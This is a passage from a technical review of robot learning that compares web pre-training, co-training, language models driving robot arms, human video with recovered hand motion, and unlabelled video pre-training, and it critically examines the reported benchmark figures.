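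$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -2\,(a - wux)\,wx$$

Suppose web training has set $u = 2$, with $x = 1$ and $a = 0.8$. If $w$ starts at −0.1, the output is −0.2 and the derivative is +0.2, so training lowers $u$. If $w$ starts at +0.1, the output is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.12, so training raises $u$. The change to $u$, which was learned from an enormous amount of web data, therefore depends on the random starting value of $w$ in the new part.

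Narrow data make this worse. If the demonstrations show a cup on the table only when the task is to lift the cup, a policy can reach a low error without using the instruction. The action loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its knowledge of language or of things like dinosaurs.

Freezing the backbone looks like an obvious remedy. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), who tried it at Physical Intelligence in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that it fails, because features learned from web pictures lack details that a robot needs for control. The backbone has to learn something from robot data. Their method, knowledge insulation, controls how it does so. With $\phi$ for the parameters of the backbone and $\psi$ for those of the action expert, the loss has three parts:

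$$L(\phi,\psi) = L_{\text{text}}(\phi) + L_{\text{tokens}}(\phi) + L_{\text{flow}}\big(\psi;\ \mathrm{sg}[h_\phi(o)]\big)$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ covers questions about images, $L_{\text{tokens}}$ covers robot actions written as FAST tokens, and $L_{\text{flow}}$ is the flow-matching loss of the action expert. sg means "stop gradient". The action expert receives the backbone's features $h_\phi(o)$, but training treats them as constants, so errors in the continuous movements change only $\psi$. In the two-weight example, $u$ would stay at 2 and $w$ would move towards 0.4, the value that gives the right output.

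Despite the method's name, the backbone still learns from robot data. It does so by predicting action tokens, with the same kind of loss as in its original training and without gradients passing through a randomly initialized network. When the robot runs, the action expert produces the movements, and the backbone doesn't need to output tokens. Driess and colleagues found that policies trained this way followed instructions better than those whose backbone received gradients from the action expert, as π0's did. They also needed far fewer training steps than π0.

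### What the Toyota study found

Most of this evidence comes from companies comparing their new policy with their old one. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) reports a broader comparison by the Toyota Research Institute. The researchers trained 89 policies with one basic design, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model joined to a flow-matching action network, and varied the additional training data. They tested the policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 trials on real robots.

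The roughly 4,000 hours of manipulation data consisted of 523 hours from Toyota's own robots, 1,150 hours from other robots and 2,271 hours of egocentric and other human video. There were also 50 million vision-language examples, mostly about pointing at objects and reasoning about where things are, which are closer to what a robot needs than a random sample of web pages.

Every comparison used a baseline policy trained only on the actions of Toyota's robots. Lin and colleagues added each kind of data in three ways: alongside the robot actions in a single phase, only in a first phase before the robot actions, or in both phases of two-phase training. In simulation, each policy attempted 13 tasks from its training data and 8 new ones, 50 times each, under normal conditions and again with changed lighting, textures and camera settings. On the real two-armed robot, some instructions named a familiar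 object in an unfamiliar way, such as "writing tools" for pens, and others named objects that were absent from the robot's data.

Adding vision-language data made the policies more robust to changes in appearance and better at new tasks and at following instructions. Performance on the 13 familiar tasks showed no statistically significant change. This fits the idea that web-style data supply meaning and breadth while robot demonstrations supply the movements, since familiar tasks under familiar conditions would need no extra meaning. The gains were largest when the second phase of training still included vision-language data, especially for unfamiliar objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that continued exposure keeps the model from forgetting what only those data contain. They also found that training on robot data alone weakened the backbone's understanding of images and language, and that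 the kinds of co-training that improved the policies preserved it.

Two other useful additions were also language data, written by a vision-language model. One set described what Toyota's robots were doing in their recordings, and the other described the human videos. Data from other robots helped too, but latent actions extracted from video helped only when data from the target robot were scarce.

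The best policy was trained on all the useful kinds of data combined. It succeeded on 72.6% of trials of the new simulated tasks, which Lin and colleagues call a "36.4% improvement over baseline". On the real language-following tasks, it averaged 69.4%, a 45.3% improvement. They do not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, which would imply very different baselines.

| Test | Best policy | Reported gain | Baseline if the gain is relative | Baseline if the gain is in points |
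|---|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated tasks | 72.6% | 36.4% | about 53% | about 36% |
| Real language following | 69.4% | 45.3% | about 48% | about 24% |

The term "improvement rates" in a footnote suggests that the figures are relative, in which case the gains would be about 19 and 22 points. Gains of either size are well outside the noise, since 50 trials on each of 8 tasks give a standard error of at most 2.5 points for the simulated average. But the gains come from the whole mixture, including the descriptions of human video and the data from other robots, so they cannot be credited to vision-language data alone.

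The study also didn't test what the original web training contributed, because the baseline started from the same web-trained vision-language model as every other policy. Its comparison measures the value of adding more language and image data during robot training. RT-2's comparison with RT-1 comes closer to isolating the effect of web training, but those two policies also differed in size and design.

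Lin and colleagues found that adding FAST tokens gave no overall benefit and made policies worse at new tasks, even when training included vision-language data. This is in some tension with the results for knowledge insulation. They suspect that tokens which preserve nearly every detail of a movement push the backbone towards exact actions and away from general features. FAST training worked better when it included other robots' data, so they think it could help with much larger datasets. Physical Intelligence has such datasets, so each finding may hold at the scale where it was tested. However, the Toyota comparison tested the tokens and didn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient step.

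### Language models that drive robots directly

General-purpose chat models are a useful test of whether web data supplies only meaning, because they have had a great deal of web training and, as far as their users can tell, little or no training on robot actions. If it did, such a model would identify the right object but fail to pick it up.

That is close to what happened until the middle of 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models control a simulated arm in a kitchen. After every movement, the model received new images and chose the next change in the hand's position, rotation and grip. The newer models were better at reaching and grasping, but they finished only 0 to 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when they supervised a trained VLA, but the pair still did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA couldn't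 do by itself.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee giving Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and getting a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five rounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded 22.48% of the time, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard.

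The interface handled part of the task for Astra. At each turn Astra received three camera views, the measured state of both arms, and written notes on the task and its scoring. It replied with a target position, orientation and opening for either gripper. Conventional software with no learned parts then planned a path for the joints and executed it, so Astra chose waypoints but never issued motor commands. A planner can't provide a feel for contact or correct a slip partway through.

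The results on individual tasks show where this arrangement works.

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Match an opponent's tile | 0% | 90% |

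The last row shows most clearly the difference between understanding a task and carrying out the movements. Astra could choose the right tile, but it never completed the task. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on a different simulated benchmark, describes the same pattern. Four leading language models beat the specialized policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to the best specialized policy on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily until its prompt included advice on how to hold it.

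The split depends partly on the tools the model is given. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, kept the same Astra model and changed only the software around it. The new software showed the model the whole history of the attempt, stopped every motion after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, gave it depth estimates and let it calculate 3D coordinates with code. On a selection of 111 RoboDojo attempts covering all 42 tasks, its score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100. In one set of 42 attempts, adding depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. Many of Astra's apparent failures of motor skill were failures to judge where things were, and a better view corrected them without any robot demonstrations.

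Newer models have again shifted the line between what pre-training teaches and what still needs action labels. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models as coding agents controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

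The 61 successes are unevenly spread across the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, sliding beads on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and all the models walked to the goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 successes, which leaves 21 in the other 60 attempts. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. The perfect walking, even by the weak models, suggests that a ready-made controller kept the robot upright. Only four months earlier, Berman and colleagues had found that no model could make the same type of humanoid stand up without such a controller.

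Success extends to real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Speed is a harder limit to overcome. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The engineers paused the simulated physics during the calls, which is impossible with a real robot. Phillip Isola of MIT, who calls such systems robot-use agents, expects in *Robot-Use Agents* that developers will overcome the delays and the unreliability. For now, Playground's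 *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot benchmark, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about 115 dollars in model fees.

Some evidence supports the view that text and pictures teach much more about movement than Levine's camp supposed. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those with better coding scores were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. These models control robots by writing code, so this is what one would expect if robot control were a by-product of general skill.

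But web knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model that also had extensive web training, succeeded in 0.88% of its attempts on RoboDojo with the same interface, about a twenty-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's rate. OpenAI must have changed something else, and Williams points to a jump in spatial reasoning, visible in the 3D models that Astra builds. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is also 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the odds of beating a rival. Playground's researchers believe that the laboratories have begun fine-tuning their models for robot use. If they are right, the newest scores no longer measure what a model learns from text and images alone, and the September results with GPT-6 Astra are better, though still imperfect, evidence on that question.

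Combining the two kinds of model is a natural next step. The Galbot engineers had GPT-6 Astra correct the targets and set up the contact before π0.5 took over the movement, and the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo. The pair used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra worked alone.

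## The case for human video with recovered hand motion

Levine ranks video of people among the surrogates that can at best supplement robot data, but researchers at NVIDIA, several universities and Dyna Robotics expect it to become the main source of data. Far more people than robots handle objects, and software can estimate the path of their hands from video shot with a head-worn camera. With that path attached, a recording has the same format as a demonstration from a robot with human arms. On this view, most pre-training needs no robot, and robot demonstrations are needed only at the end, to teach the policy to control a particular machine.

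Levine objected that a large network can tell hands from grippers and learn separate movements for each. Supporters of using human video respond by describing hand and gripper movements with the same numbers, axes and units, so that the same part of the network produces both. To test whether this works, researchers add human video, keep the robot data fixed, and see whether the robot gets better.

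The view also influences robot design. In TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, an October 2026 interview, Dyna co-founder Jason Ma says that skills a model learns from people carry over better to more human-like robots. His company settled on a wheeled base with a human-like upper body, but left out five-fingered hands because he thinks the hardware isn't ready for daily work.

### From a head-worn camera to an action label

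A head-worn camera moves with its wearer, so software has to separate the hand's movement from the head's. It tracks fixed features of the room, such as the corner of a table, from frame to frame to work out the camera's path, a method called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). For *EgoVerse*, a data set pooled by university laboratories and companies, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues equipped the laboratories with 75-gram glasses that have two extra side cameras for SLAM. These cameras also track hands that leave the main camera's view. Other contributors can record video with a head-mounted iPhone and upload it.

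Next, a hand-tracking model estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on each hand. The wrist point, with its rotation, serves as the end effector. Ma and colleagues express it relative to the camera:

$$T_{CE}(t) = T_{WC}(t)^{-1}\, T_{WE}(t)$$

At time $t$, $T_{WE}$ is the wrist's position and rotation in the room, $T_{WC}$ is the camera's, and $T_{CE}$ is the wrist's position and rotation relative to the camera. Suppose the camera is 20 cm to the right of some mark in the room and the wrist is 50 cm to the right of the same mark, with no rotation. The wrist is then 30 cm to the right of the camera. If the head-mounted camera moves another 10 cm to the right while the hand stays still, the wrist is only 20 cm to the right of the camera. This matches the image, where the hand has shifted left, but the label now records hand movement when only the head moved.

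Zheng and colleagues avoid this in EgoScale by measuring the wrist against its own pose at the start of each chunk, $\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t$, which doesn't change when only the head moves. Neither choice is clearly better. Ma and colleagues got 62.0% success in changed scenes with positions measured from the camera and 58.1% with relative movements. They returned to relative movements for a later model meant to run on unfamiliar robots, because camera placement differs between robots.

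The hand must also become a gripper. As a formula, the 0-to-1 scale for its opening is

$$g = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d - c}{w - c}\right)\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and $c$ and $w$ are the gaps that count as closed and fully open. Each source of video has its own reference distances, so the same gap can produce different numbers. With references of 2 and 10 cm, a gap of 4 cm scores 0.25. This does little harm if the policy later fine-tunes on one robot and learns that robot's scale. For the model that has to work without fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues instead divide every gap, human or robot, by 12 cm, and 4 cm always scores 0.33.

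The last step is to discard much of the data. Ma and colleagues drop clips in which the hands are out of view or so close to the lens that nothing else is visible. If only one hand is in view, they train on that hand and ignore the other. They compare each hand's path with a smoothed copy and cut the clip where the two differ sharply, since a wrist that jumps 30 cm between frames is a tracking error. They also check for movement in sliding windows of 32 frames and discard any chunk in which fewer than 70% of the windows contain it.

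This filtering and a final selection left 50,000 of about 104,000 hours, in nearly 36 million clips that average five seconds. About 40,700 of the hours kept are web video from HumanNet, so most of the labels were estimated after filming.

### Making the sources agree

Data sets follow different coordinate conventions, and the differences are easy to overlook. The vertical axis points down in EgoVerse's camera coordinates but up in those of Ma and colleagues. Without conversion, a hand that rises 10 cm is labelled −10 in one source and +10 in another. Ma and colleagues also fix the wrist axes, with one running towards the middle knuckle and another towards the thumb, and compute a constant rotation to align each source with them.

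To find out how much this matters, Ma and colleagues built a 1,000-hour mixture from four sources and pre-trained two models on the same clips, one with aligned labels and the other with raw labels. They then fine-tuned both models on the same demonstrations for RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They tested each model 50 times on each task under each of three conditions.

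| Test condition | Raw labels | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| New backgrounds and table textures | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height | 18.0% | 26.4% |

Each figure comes from 2,500 attempts, so chance would move it by about one point. The gaps are therefore real for these two models. The aligned model also led at every tested stage of pre-training. The two models predicted video about equally well, but the aligned one predicted actions better, so the benefit came through the action labels rather than the video.

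A model trained on 1,000 hours from a single source, EgoSuite-Open100K, reached 48.2% in the changed scenes. The raw mixture did worse, although it was more varied, and the aligned mixture did better. Pooling data sets without converting them can therefore hurt more than the extra variety helps. Training on the raw mixture still worked better than using no human video, perhaps because the network can often recognize which source a clip comes from and learn that source's convention. Levine warned about this ability, but here it may limit the damage from mismatched labels.

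### EgoScale

Zheng and colleagues published the first large test of this approach in February 2026. Most of their 20,854 hours of video came from homes, shops and workshops, covering 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks. They trained a VLA on the video to predict wrist movement and the 22 joint angles of a robot hand. They tested it on a robot with two such hands, using five tasks that are hard for a machine: rolling a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task except shirt rolling, for which they recorded 20.

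They repeated the pre-training with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The error in predicting the hand movements of people in held-out film followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on the curve. Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as the number of hours, but that can't be right as printed, because the error would turn negative above about 3,000 hours. The formula works if $D$ counts thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,854, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002.

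A model's error on human video does not by itself show how well it will perform on a robot. Zheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model directly on the robot tasks, and the average score rose with every increase in video, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so a robot that grasps the tongs but doesn't move the fruit still earns 0.4. Each model made roughly a hundred attempts, which is more than enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.71.

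The finger labels were essential. When the engineers pre-trained on wrist movement alone, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, most of all with the tongs and the cards. Predicting the position of each fingertip worked better on some tasks but was inconsistent, because a small fingertip error could produce an impossible pose for the joints. Recipes that reduce the hand to one number for the gripper can suit robots with grippers, but they discard the finger motion that a robot with fingers most needs.

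The full recipe adds the mid-training stage on matched human and robot recordings. Training with large-scale human video but without this stage worked better on most tasks than training with this stage but without the video, and using both worked best.

Mid-training mattered most when there was almost no robot data. Zheng and colleagues gave the policy one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human demonstrations filmed in a matching set-up. It scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, while models that had skipped either stage failed. The marking scheme gives credit for each fold, so the 0.88 may be an average of partial scores rather than the share of shirts fully folded. Their project page also shows the robot folding towels during mid-training, so it was extending a folding skill it had already practised.

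### Open-HumanWAM, from 100 to 50,000 hours

EgoScale's largest data set was only about 20 times the size of its smallest. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a 500-fold range of data set sizes and released their video, code and models. They pre-trained copies of HumanWAM-Vanilla on different amounts of human video, then fine-tuned every copy on the same 50 demonstrations per RoboTwin task, recorded in plain scenes. The scaling tests used only simulated robots, which made 2,500 attempts per condition practical.

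The success rate, in per cent, followed

$$SR = a + b\,\log_{10} H$$

where $H$ is the number of hours. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of points, $b$. For the version of the model that sees only the current frame when it chooses actions, $b$ was 4.43 in familiar scenes, 15.88 with new backgrounds and textures, and 10.24 with everything randomized. Going from 100 to 10,000 hours is two tenfold steps, so the law predicts a gain of 2 × 15.88 ≈ 32 points in the scenes with new backgrounds. The measured rise was from 25.2% to 58.1%, or 33 points.

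| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Fitted line ($a$ = −4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| 500 | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 48.2% | 43.1% |
| 5,000 | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| 10,000 | 58.1% | 59.0% |

The results agree with a straight line at both ends but bend in between. Going from 100 to 1,000 hours added 23 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 10. Five data points are too few to show whether the gains are tailing off, but they fit that pattern as well as they fit a straight line.

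The other version of the model, which predicts the coming frames before it acts, shows no such slowdown. It went from 49.1% at 100 hours to 62.4% at 5,000 and 73.2% at 50,000, so the last tenfold step added nearly 11 points. In familiar scenes it stayed between 87% and 89% however much video it was trained on. Human video did little to improve the model under the conditions of the demonstrations, but it helped the model keep doing the tasks when the surroundings changed.

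Under a logarithmic law, each added hour of human video helps less than the one before. The first 100 hours raised this version's success rate from 29.2% to 49.1%, and the next 49,900 hours added another 24 points. At that pace, about 9 points per tenfold increase in video, reaching 90% would take around four million hours. The law must fail somewhere above the range of the data, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

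Ma and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 10,000 training steps, fine-tuned and tested the copies, and reported the best one separately for each test condition. The copy that did best in familiar scenes did not always handle changes best, so a single policy may not have achieved all the reported scores. Choosing the best of up to ten noisy results also inflates each score, probably by a point or two, which is small compared with the 33-point rise.

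The bigger complication is that models trained on the larger collections also used more computing. Ma and colleagues used 512 examples per training step for the 100-hour collection and 8,192 for the 50,000-hour one, because models trained on small collections stopped improving early and sometimes got worse with further training. This is a sensible way to get the best result from each collection, but it means the slope reflects the combined effect of more video and more computing.

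Most human video comes from a single head-mounted camera, while many robots also have a camera on each wrist. When Ma and colleagues added wrist views during fine-tuning, the first version of the model's score with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to about 34%. The version that predicts frames lost only 2.5 points, and it recovered most of them after mid-training on video of people wearing wrist cameras.

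In the same series of experiments, human video with hand labels reduced the number of robot demonstrations a task required. At 500 hours or more, it also outperformed the same amount of robot recordings. Human video helped much less without the labels.

### Hours or variety

A larger collection usually covers more kinds of task in more places, so a scaling curve can't show whether the hours or the variety caused the improvement. Ma and colleagues separated the two effects with two series of collections from EgoSuite-Open100K. In one series, variety grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. In the other, every collection covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes.

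With new backgrounds, the series with growing variety rose more steeply, by an extra 4.73 points per tenfold increase in hours. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should increase variety and hours together. But both series end at the same 5,000-hour collection, so the steeper line must start lower. A hundred hours spread over 2,288 tasks must therefore have produced a robot that scored about 8 points higher, on the fitted lines, than a hundred hours spread over 62. The more useful advice is to get variety first, whatever the budget.

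Punamiya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real robots in several laboratories. When they had little data, recording in more scenes did the most to help a policy work in a new place, while adding demonstrators mainly helped it cope with unfamiliar people. In related work, Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video began to overfit, improving on the training video while getting worse on new video, but that models trained on 10,000 hours or more did not.

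### Does the trend hold on real robots?

Ma and colleagues ran a small test on a physical two-armed robot, using four tasks, such as folding a towel and tidying a desk, with 50 demonstrations of each. The policy trained without human video succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, and the one pre-trained on 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 87.5%. When they changed the tablecloth and the lighting, the policy without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts and the one with it in 27. Because the test compared only no human video with the full 50,000 hours, it can't show whether each additional hour helps.

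*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) adds some intermediate data points. It compares pre-training on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video with hand labels, keeping the robot data fixed and running 20 trials on each of four dexterous tasks. Success rose with each increase in video. Every model had the same number of training steps, so more computing can't explain the result. A fixed number of steps has the opposite weakness, since the smaller collections repeat more often and may overfit. The trend has now appeared under both ways of setting the training budget, which makes it more believable than either result alone would.

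Other groups also report better results with more human video. In HumanScale, Ma, Bi and colleagues found that the error in predicting a real robot's recorded actions fell with the logarithm of the hours of human video, from 100 to 5,000, and that the trend was tighter for tasks outside the fine-tuning data. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, used nested subsets of the company's human video, from 10% to all of it. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from topicqueue's newsletter on robot learning, the subsets ranged from roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours, and the score on a real robot was still rising at the largest amount.

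One careful result points the other way. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a robot's success rate across three real tasks was 55.0% with no human video, 58.3% with 1,000 hours of video with hand-motion labels, 75.0% with 3,000 hours and 55.0% again with 5,000. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, and chance would rarely produce a fall of 20 points. But the fall comes entirely from one task with a cup, where successes dropped from 20 out of 20 to 8, while results on the other two barely changed. The paper promotes a different kind of label, which gave steadily better results over the same range, so its developers had less reason to tune the hand-motion version. Still, more video with hand-motion labels doesn't guarantee a better robot on any given task.

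Punamiya and colleagues offer a possible reason for the unevenness. In their experiments, more human data produced steady gains only when the training also included aligned data, in which people and the robot did the same tasks in similar scenes. Open-HumanWAM and the EgoScale scaling runs improved without such data. Scale may explain the difference. The whole EgoVerse collection has 1,362 hours, while tens of thousands of hours may cover enough ordinary kitchens and desks to make aligned data unnecessary. EgoScale's one-demonstration test fits this explanation, since aligned recordings were indispensable in that test, where robot data was scarcest.

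### DYNA-2 and the million-hour claim

The largest experiment is Dyna Robotics' DYNA-2, a world-action model announced in August 2026 and pre-trained on more than a million hours of egocentric video. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes this as "training on pure video instead of scarce action data". That wording is misleading because, although the pre-training used no robot data, the video carries pseudo-action labels taken from tracked wrist poses and grasps, as topicqueue explains.

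gmagazine, which reprints a summary of the company's technical report from the site MarkTechPost, gives the details. Dyna's engineers pre-trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each collection contained the smaller ones and drew on the same sources in the same proportions, so that only the amount changed. They then measured how well each model predicted the recorded actions of real robots that it had never trained on, in 39 tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 14 tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task, and ran it on three types of robot.

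| Hours of human video | Error on unseen robot recordings | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

The company fits the error with a power law, $0.306 \times D^{-0.0713}$, with $D$ in hours. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by $10^{-0.0713} \approx 0.85$, a 15% cut. The measured cuts were 3%, 29% and 6%, so most of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Four points with one large jump in the middle don't establish the press release's claim that robots improve "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data".

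The mean score rose by 8 points in the final step, from 45% to 53%, but most of that gain may come from one task. The lockbox task went from 0% to 90%, which would add about 6.4 points to the mean of the 14 tasks if it is scored on the same scale as the others. The remaining 13 tasks would then have risen only from about 48% to 50%. The million-hour model was the best on 9 of the 14 tasks. Learning to turn a key is an important result, and perhaps the most interesting one in the table, but it does not show steady progress across tasks.

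The press release gives 15 benchmark tasks and 13 minutes of robot data for the bottle cap, while the technical report gives 14 tasks and about 10 minutes. The press release also says success in high-precision manufacturing rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%. According to topicqueue, that gain comes from a single task, and the 53% average is the fairer headline figure.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Dyna has released no model, code or data. Its own staff designed, ran and scored the 39 prediction tasks and the 14 robot tasks, and the company chose the people who judged DYNA-2 against its older model. However, 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from the public ABC data, so another laboratory could pre-train its own model and see whether its error on them falls in the same way. Dyna's large jump ends at 100,000 hours. Ma and colleagues' public collection has only 50,000, but NVIDIA's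 100,000 public hours of tracked human motion would be enough to repeat that step.

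## The case for video with no action labels

Every clip in Dyna's million-hour collection came with an estimate of where the wrists were. Some researchers think even this much labelling is unnecessary. They argue that a model trained to predict what happens next in ordinary video has to learn how objects move, how hands hold them and what a half-finished task looks like, which is most of what a robot needs to know. Only a thin final layer would then have to learn a given robot's commands, from a small set of labelled recordings.

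A model that only predicts frames can train on video shot from any angle, without aligning wrist axes. Hand tracking works only on clips in which the hands are clearly visible, and Ma and colleagues kept less than half of their video after filtering and selection. Runway, a company best known for its video generators, argues in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) that people film more of everyday life each day than any robot laboratory could record by teleoperation. It compares its approach to language models, which learn the structure of the world from text and then cope with settings that differ from their training data.

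*ZimaBlue* (2026), from a group called Joy Future Academy, gives the technical version of the argument. A VLA has to use its scarce labelled robot data to learn both how to issue commands and how the physical world behaves, even though plentiful video could teach the latter.

### Which predictions need labels

*LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on four kinds of prediction, which show clearly where labels are needed. As above, $o_t$ is the current observation, $F_t$ the coming frames and $A_t$ the coming actions.

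| Prediction | Formula | Question it answers | Needs action labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | $p(A_t \mid o_t)$ | What should the robot do now? | Yes |
| Forward dynamics | $p(F_t \mid o_t, A_t)$ | What will happen if it does this? | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | $p(A_t \mid o_t, F_t)$ | Which action led from this frame to those? | Yes |
| Visual forecasting | $p(F_t \mid o_t)$ | What will probably happen next? | No |

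Their collection has about 34,000 hours of data, including 10,000 hours of video of people with no action labels. This video is used only to train forecasting. Clumsy or noisy demonstrations are used to train forecasting and dynamics, because they still correctly record what each movement does, but they are not used to train the policy.

A rule of probability turns the table into an argument:

$$p(F_t, A_t \mid o_t) = p(F_t \mid o_t) \times p(A_t \mid o_t, F_t)$$

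The left side is a world-action model. The right side splits it into a forecast, which needs no action labels, and an inverse dynamics model, which needs them. Advocates of video pre-training believe the forecast is the hard part.

The cup from the earlier example shows why they might be right. A policy that sees only the current image has to decide whether to go round the cup on the left or the right, which depends on the task, the clutter and what comes afterwards. Once a forecast shows the gripper passing on the left, the inverse dynamics model only has to work out how far the gripper moved between frames. That is mostly a geometry problem, and it is the same whether the robot is clearing a table or folding a shirt. A modest labelled set could therefore serve many tasks.

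This split works only when both models deal with the same body. A model trained only on video of people will predict human hands, but a robot's inverse dynamics model needs frames that show the robot's arm. Most of the systems below therefore also train on some robot video.

### Features from video

The earliest and most modest approach used video only to improve a robot's visual perception. R3M, which researchers at Stanford and Meta released in 2022, is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. It was trained on video of people's daily activities, with no action labels. One training objective was to make the features of a frame closer to those of a frame soon after it than to those of a later frame in the same clip. Another tied the features to written descriptions of what the person was doing.

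The developers then froze R3M and trained a small policy on top of it by behaviour cloning, which was the only step that used action labels. A robot arm in a real apartment learned several tasks from 20 demonstrations each. But R3M processes one frame at a time and cannot forecast, so the robot still learned everything about movement from the demonstrations. Later methods try to learn movement from video too.

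### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

OpenAI's Video PreTraining, also from 2022, did this in the computer game Minecraft. The company paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. Engineers used those recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which inferred the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

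The inverse dynamics model's task was easier than the policy's because it used later frames as well as earlier ones. If the view has swung left, the player clearly moved the mouse left, but predicting the swing beforehand requires knowing what the player wants. After further training by reinforcement learning, the policy could craft diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

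This recipe used action labels at the beginning and throughout the large training stage, although a network generated most of them. It worked cleanly because everyone who posts Minecraft videos plays in the same "body", so the keys that move a stranger's character also move the agent's. In robotics, an inverse dynamics model trained on one robot can label more video of that robot, including the synthetic video that NVIDIA's DreamGen produces, but a video of a person peeling a potato has no correct label among that robot's actions.

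### Latent actions

Latent actions get around this by replacing the unseen action with a code that a model learns. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* lists LAPA (Latent Action Pretraining) as the method that learns such codes without any true robot labels. LAPA works in four steps.

The method starts with two frames from the same video, perhaps a second apart. An encoder $E$ turns them into a short list of numbers meant to describe the change between the frames.

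The second step replaces that list with the nearest entry in a small table of codes, called a codebook, and asks a decoder $D$ to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and the code:

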